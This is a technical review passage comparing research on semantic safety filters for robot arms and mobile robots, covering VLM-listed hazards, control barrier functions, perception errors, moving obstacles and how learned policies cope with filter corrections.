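Brunke and colleagues guarantee that an arm that satisfies the semantic constraints at the start will continue to satisfy them. Keeping water off a laptop also requires that GPT-4o has listed the hazard, that the map shows the laptop under the right name and in the right place, and that the laptop stays there. The filter must work on a real computer as it does in theory, and the danger must be describable as a forbidden region. If a learned policy drives the arm, it must also be able to deliver the cup of water when the filter corrects its actions. Since 2024, several groups have tested these conditions, usually while trying to relax one of them.

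### The hazard list

GPT-4o found 99% of the reference hazards when asked about them one at a time, though the reference set was small. Later results for other models look much worse, but the tasks were different.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven VLMs on 500 images from simulated manipulation tasks. Each question named one or more objects that the robot had to leave alone and asked whether the robot had disturbed any of them. Half the images showed such a failure. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures and correctly labeled 95.2% of the safe images. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but correctly labeled only 35.6% of the safe images. Two models labeled every image safe.

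This tests visual perception more than common sense. The model is given the rule and must work out from a single moment whether a milk carton has moved or tipped. In the 2024 system, by contrast, GPT-4o saw no image and had to know that water can damage a laptop. The 56.4% is therefore not comparable with the 99%, but it does suggest that these VLMs would be poor at checking, during a run, whether a filter had worked.

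In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to hazard listing. They built pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The VLM Qwen3-VL-32B read the instruction, looked at the scene and decided whether to stop the robot. Averaged over seven categories, it caught 77% of the hazardous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones. It caught every fire and electrical hazard but missed every task that would damage or lose someone's property, such as throwing away a wallet. The main test suite has only ten pairs of tasks, so the property result may come from one or two scenarios.

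Chen and colleagues also tried the judge without the image. It caught 92% of hazards instead of 83% in that comparison, but its false alarms rose from 14% to 25%. GPT-4o's lists, also made from text alone, similarly had few misses but many unnecessary constraints. Adding images might therefore remove some unnecessary constraints, at the risk of missing more hazards.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have experts write the safety rules instead of a model, on the grounds that the responsible institution should decide what counts as unsafe. But experts forget things too, and they would have to anticipate the objects in each household.

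### Names and shapes

Even a correct list doesn't help if the column is in the wrong place. The clearest measurements of this problem come from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which added a CBF collision filter called AEGIS to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to motor commands. A VLM identifies the one obstacle that matters most, and a detector finds it in the image. The software then takes the obstacle's points from depth data captured from two viewpoints and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, so AEGIS protects the gripper's whole volume, whereas the semantic filter protects a single point.

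Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the VLM has assessed the scene accurately, the software has filtered the points precisely, and the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. In their simulated tasks, which placed obstacles beside the target or directly in the robot's way, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 18.7% to 77.9% when the policy controlled only the gripper's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could also rotate the gripper.

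Even with a valid proof, the filter allowed collisions in 22% to 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors: the VLM named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software removed too many points. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which removes stray measurements but could also remove part of the object, such as the neck of a bottle. In other cases the forearm hit something, because the filter covers only the gripper.

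These percentages count contacts in the simulator, whereas Brunke and colleagues scored violations against regions that their own system had drawn. The AEGIS figures therefore better show how well a conditional guarantee protects when nobody ensures that its conditions hold. They come from scenes designed to cause collisions, so they are not everyday failure rates. The 2024 system also mapped its table from at least 50 images, which probably gave it more accurate object shapes. But it also depended on object names, and a wrong name can remove a constraint. AEGIS guards only against collisions, so it would not stop the robot from carrying water over a laptop.

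### Scenes that change

Brunke and colleagues map the table before the arm starts and rely on that map afterwards. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter set up this way with moving obstacles. They added obstacles to the AEGIS test scenes that travel between two points in 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm can move.

Their own filter, KNOWS, locates every object again at each control step, 20 times a second. A VLM is too slow to pick out the obstacles at that rate, so KNOWS uses one of the attention heads inside the VLA. An attention head weights different parts of the input, and this one concentrates on the object the robot is about to reach for. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

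| Obstacle | No filter | Filter fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the robot's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

Against moving obstacles, the fixed filter was barely better than no filter, and updating the obstacles' positions cut collisions by about 44 percentage points. When nothing moved, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter, partly because the fixed filter got the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator.

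KNOWS updates positions but keeps the ellipsoids from the start of the episode, so a bottle that falls over is still modeled as upright. Its constraint also has no term for the obstacle's speed, so each step treats the obstacle as stationary. Park and colleagues call their barrier "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate".

If someone put a phone down next to the laptop, the robot would have to update its hazard list as well as track the laptop. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does this for mobile robots. CORE starts with no map and no specific rules. A VLM repeatedly processes images from the robot's camera and writes rules such as "avoid the area around the wet floor sign". Other software finds the sign in the image and uses depth data to mark the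 area on a floor grid. A grid cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations in it were safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area.

In 60 simulated runs, CORE handled 95% correctly, compared with 55% for a method in which an LLM wrote the rules before deployment. In the half of the runs that sent the robot toward a danger, the success rates were 93% and 17%. Ravichandran and colleagues present the second method as similar to earlier work, including that of Brunke and colleagues. But it represents the 2024 system poorly, because its LLM had to write generic rules in advance, while the 2024 system gave GPT-4o the names of the objects on the table.

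CORE's guarantee is probabilistic and starts from m, the chance that the VLM detects an unsafe region in one look from a given distance. If looks were independent, the chance that k of them all miss the region would be (1 − m)^k. With m = 0.8, two looks would both miss it 4% of the time, and three would all miss it 0.8% of the time. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one look will probably still be hard to recognise in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore choose a cautious value for m and reserve a third of the permitted risk for places where the VLM cannot detect the hazard at all. The robot must also move slowly enough to get enough looks. The VLM takes 4.1 seconds per answer, so a robot travelling at half a metre per second gets about two answers while it crosses the 4 metres assumed safe at the start.

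The result is a certificate that 90% of trajectories stay safe, provided that m is right. The team calibrated m on 100 images from its own test environments. CORE avoided the danger in 28 of 30 simulated runs, which is consistent with the certificate but is only weak evidence for it, because the 95% confidence interval is 78% to 99%. For a robot arm, the delay is a bigger problem. The VLM takes about four seconds to answer, and in that time a gripper moving at 0.2 metres per second travels about 80 centimetres, enough to cross many tables.

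### The filter on a real machine

The guarantee also requires the arm to start in the safe set, but a semantic constraint takes effect when the arm picks something up. If the arm picks up a fork lying next to a power strip, the gripper is already inside the forbidden region around the strip, so h is negative as soon as the constraint exists. If α(h) is negative there, the filter steers the fork outward, but the guarantee that the fork never enters the region does not hold. CORE needs a similar assumption that a map update never places the robot inside a newly discovered unsafe area.

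Starting with a negative h can also leave the QP without a solution. As long as every h is zero or more and nothing in the scene moves, standing still satisfies all four groups of inequalities, because ḣ is then zero. Ravichandran and colleagues use the same argument for their mobile robot. Once an h is negative, the condition requires it to rise, so standing still is no longer allowed. If a joint limit or another forbidden region blocks the way out, no permitted command exists. KNOWS makes an emergency stop when its QP has no solution.

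The guarantee also depends on timing, because the filter checks a command at one instant and the arm then follows it until the next check. This is harmless in most positions. At 30 checks per second, a gripper moving at 0.2 metres per second travels about 7 millimetres between checks. If its path curves with a radius of half a metre, it strays from a straight line by less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time.

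Brunke and colleagues described the exception in their 2024 paper on discrete-time filters. In their simulation, a simple system modelled on a quadrotor left the safe set even though the filter ran a thousand times a second. At some states, the command has no immediate effect on h. The CBF condition then permits any command, so the filter passes on the controller's command, however large. By the next check, the system may already be outside the safe set. The filter can also switch rapidly on and off near the boundary, which is called chattering.

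One of their remedies adds a penalty that pulls the command toward a known safe backup controller wherever the command has little influence on h. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), combines several barrier functions to keep the filter active. It also derives a maximum time between checks that keeps the system safe throughout the interval.

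The semantic filter is probably less exposed to this problem. The gripper has to stay outside a convex column, so a straight sideways move takes it away from danger, whereas the quadrotor had to stay inside an ellipse, where a sideways move near the edge leads out. For a gripper near such a column, timing errors are also tiny compared with mapping errors. Mapping a laptop 2 centimetres from its true position causes an error hundreds of times larger than the timing error in the example above. CORE's 30 runs on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot also support this. Four failed, one because the VLM's rule was too strict and three because the software misidentified or misplaced something, but none because the CBF did not enforce its constraint.

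The guarantee does not cover tilt, because the filter only penalises rotation. At best, the proof shows that the gripper will stay out of the column above the laptop, but the cup could still tip.

### Hazards that are not places

Ye and colleagues give "do not point a knife at a human" as an example of a rule that is hard to translate from camera images into a mathematical constraint. The formula itself is easy if the robot knows the blade's direction and the person's position. For example, h could be the angle between the blade and the line to the person, minus a minimum of 30 degrees. But the 2024 system lets GPT-4o choose only from 12 spatial relationships, caution and a limit on rotation, and none of these expresses a direction relative to a person who may be moving. An engineer would have to add the new type of constraint and software to track the person.

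NEUPRO, the alternative from Ye and colleagues, expresses hazards as logical rules. For example, a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. A neural network estimates from an image how likely each condition is to be true, and the software multiplies the estimates. If the conditions score 0.9 and 0.8, the rule scores 0.72. A person can then see which condition led to the verdict.

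NEUPRO judged 92% of test images correctly across seven tasks, compared with 55% for the small VLM Qwen3.5 9B. In one test, which closely resembles the cup and sponge example, a hard object such as a cup is unsafe above a laptop and a soft one such as a towel is safe. NEUPRO judged every image in this test correctly. Qwen3.5 flagged none of the hard objects without the rules in its prompt and 36% with them. However, NEUPRO classifies still photographs, so it can identify a knife pointing at someone but does not compute a movement that turns the knife away.

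Ye and colleagues criticise Brunke and colleagues for still translating semantic information into task-specific mathematical constraints. That translation limits which hazards the system can handle, but it also gives the QP constraints to enforce at every control step. Its input is a readable list, so anyone can check whether it includes (laptop, above).

Tabbara and colleagues tried a filter without a hand-built translation, using a neural network that receives the camera images, the robot's joint data and a written constraint such as "avoid the milk box". The network estimates how safe the worst outcome of each proposed action would be. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those it rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original. The team trained the network in simulation, using exact distances to define failure, because the VLMs were not reliable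 enough to label failures.

When the robot had to grab a block and carry it to a goal, the filter cut collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Poor vision explains only part of the loss, because a version given exact object positions had the same collision rate and only 60% success. In a separate test, the robot hit the object it was supposed to avoid in 26% of runs with familiar objects and 52% with new ones. But the learned filter could enforce a rule that no fixed forbidden region can express. When the robot had to stack three coloured blocks in a set order, it grasped the right ones in 80% of runs with the filter and in none without it.

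Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter guarantees nothing. On these results, the explicit filter is the better choice wherever a region can describe the hazard. Adding an object requires a new list entry and a new shape, but no retraining. An engineer can also trace a failure to the list, the label, the shape or the QP.

If the task itself is dangerous, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, a policy can also learn to refuse. On a real arm, Chen and colleagues found that a VLA trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of their dangerous versions. After they added examples of refusal to the training data, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in tasks where the safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing an object to a baby. This approach requires retraining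 each policy, and it offers no guarantee either.

### Policies that have to cope with corrections

With AEGIS's filter, a learned policy's average task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5% when the policy controlled the gripper's full motion, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The likely cause, according to Hu and colleagues, is that the filter can push the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to return to the task.

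Römer and colleagues, whose CBF comparison had shown a much larger loss, avoid the problem by keeping the arm on the policy's intended path. Before each small movement, their filter checks whether the arm could still stop along that path in time, given how far nearby objects could move at their maximum speed. If not, the arm starts to brake. In real tasks where the robot sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to a printed face, the policies succeeded 80% of the time with the filter and 79% without it. They broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps without the filter and in none with it.

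Braking works when the hazard goes away by itself, as when a person moves their hand. A laptop stays where it is, so the arm would wait at the edge of the column indefinitely. Römer and colleagues therefore present their method as one for moving obstacles. The semantic filter has to let the arm go around the column, so the policy must be able to continue from positions off its usual path.

Park and colleagues found a signal that might at least warn of failure. In 80 long episodes, they measured how strongly the VLA's attention focused on its target early on. This measure separated episodes that later succeeded from those that failed with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

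Hu and colleagues suggest training policies on more data from the states a robot reaches when a safety filter changes its actions. Most existing robot demonstrations were recorded without a filter, so they contain few of these states. Demonstrations recorded with the filter on, as in Brunke and colleagues' user study, would include them.
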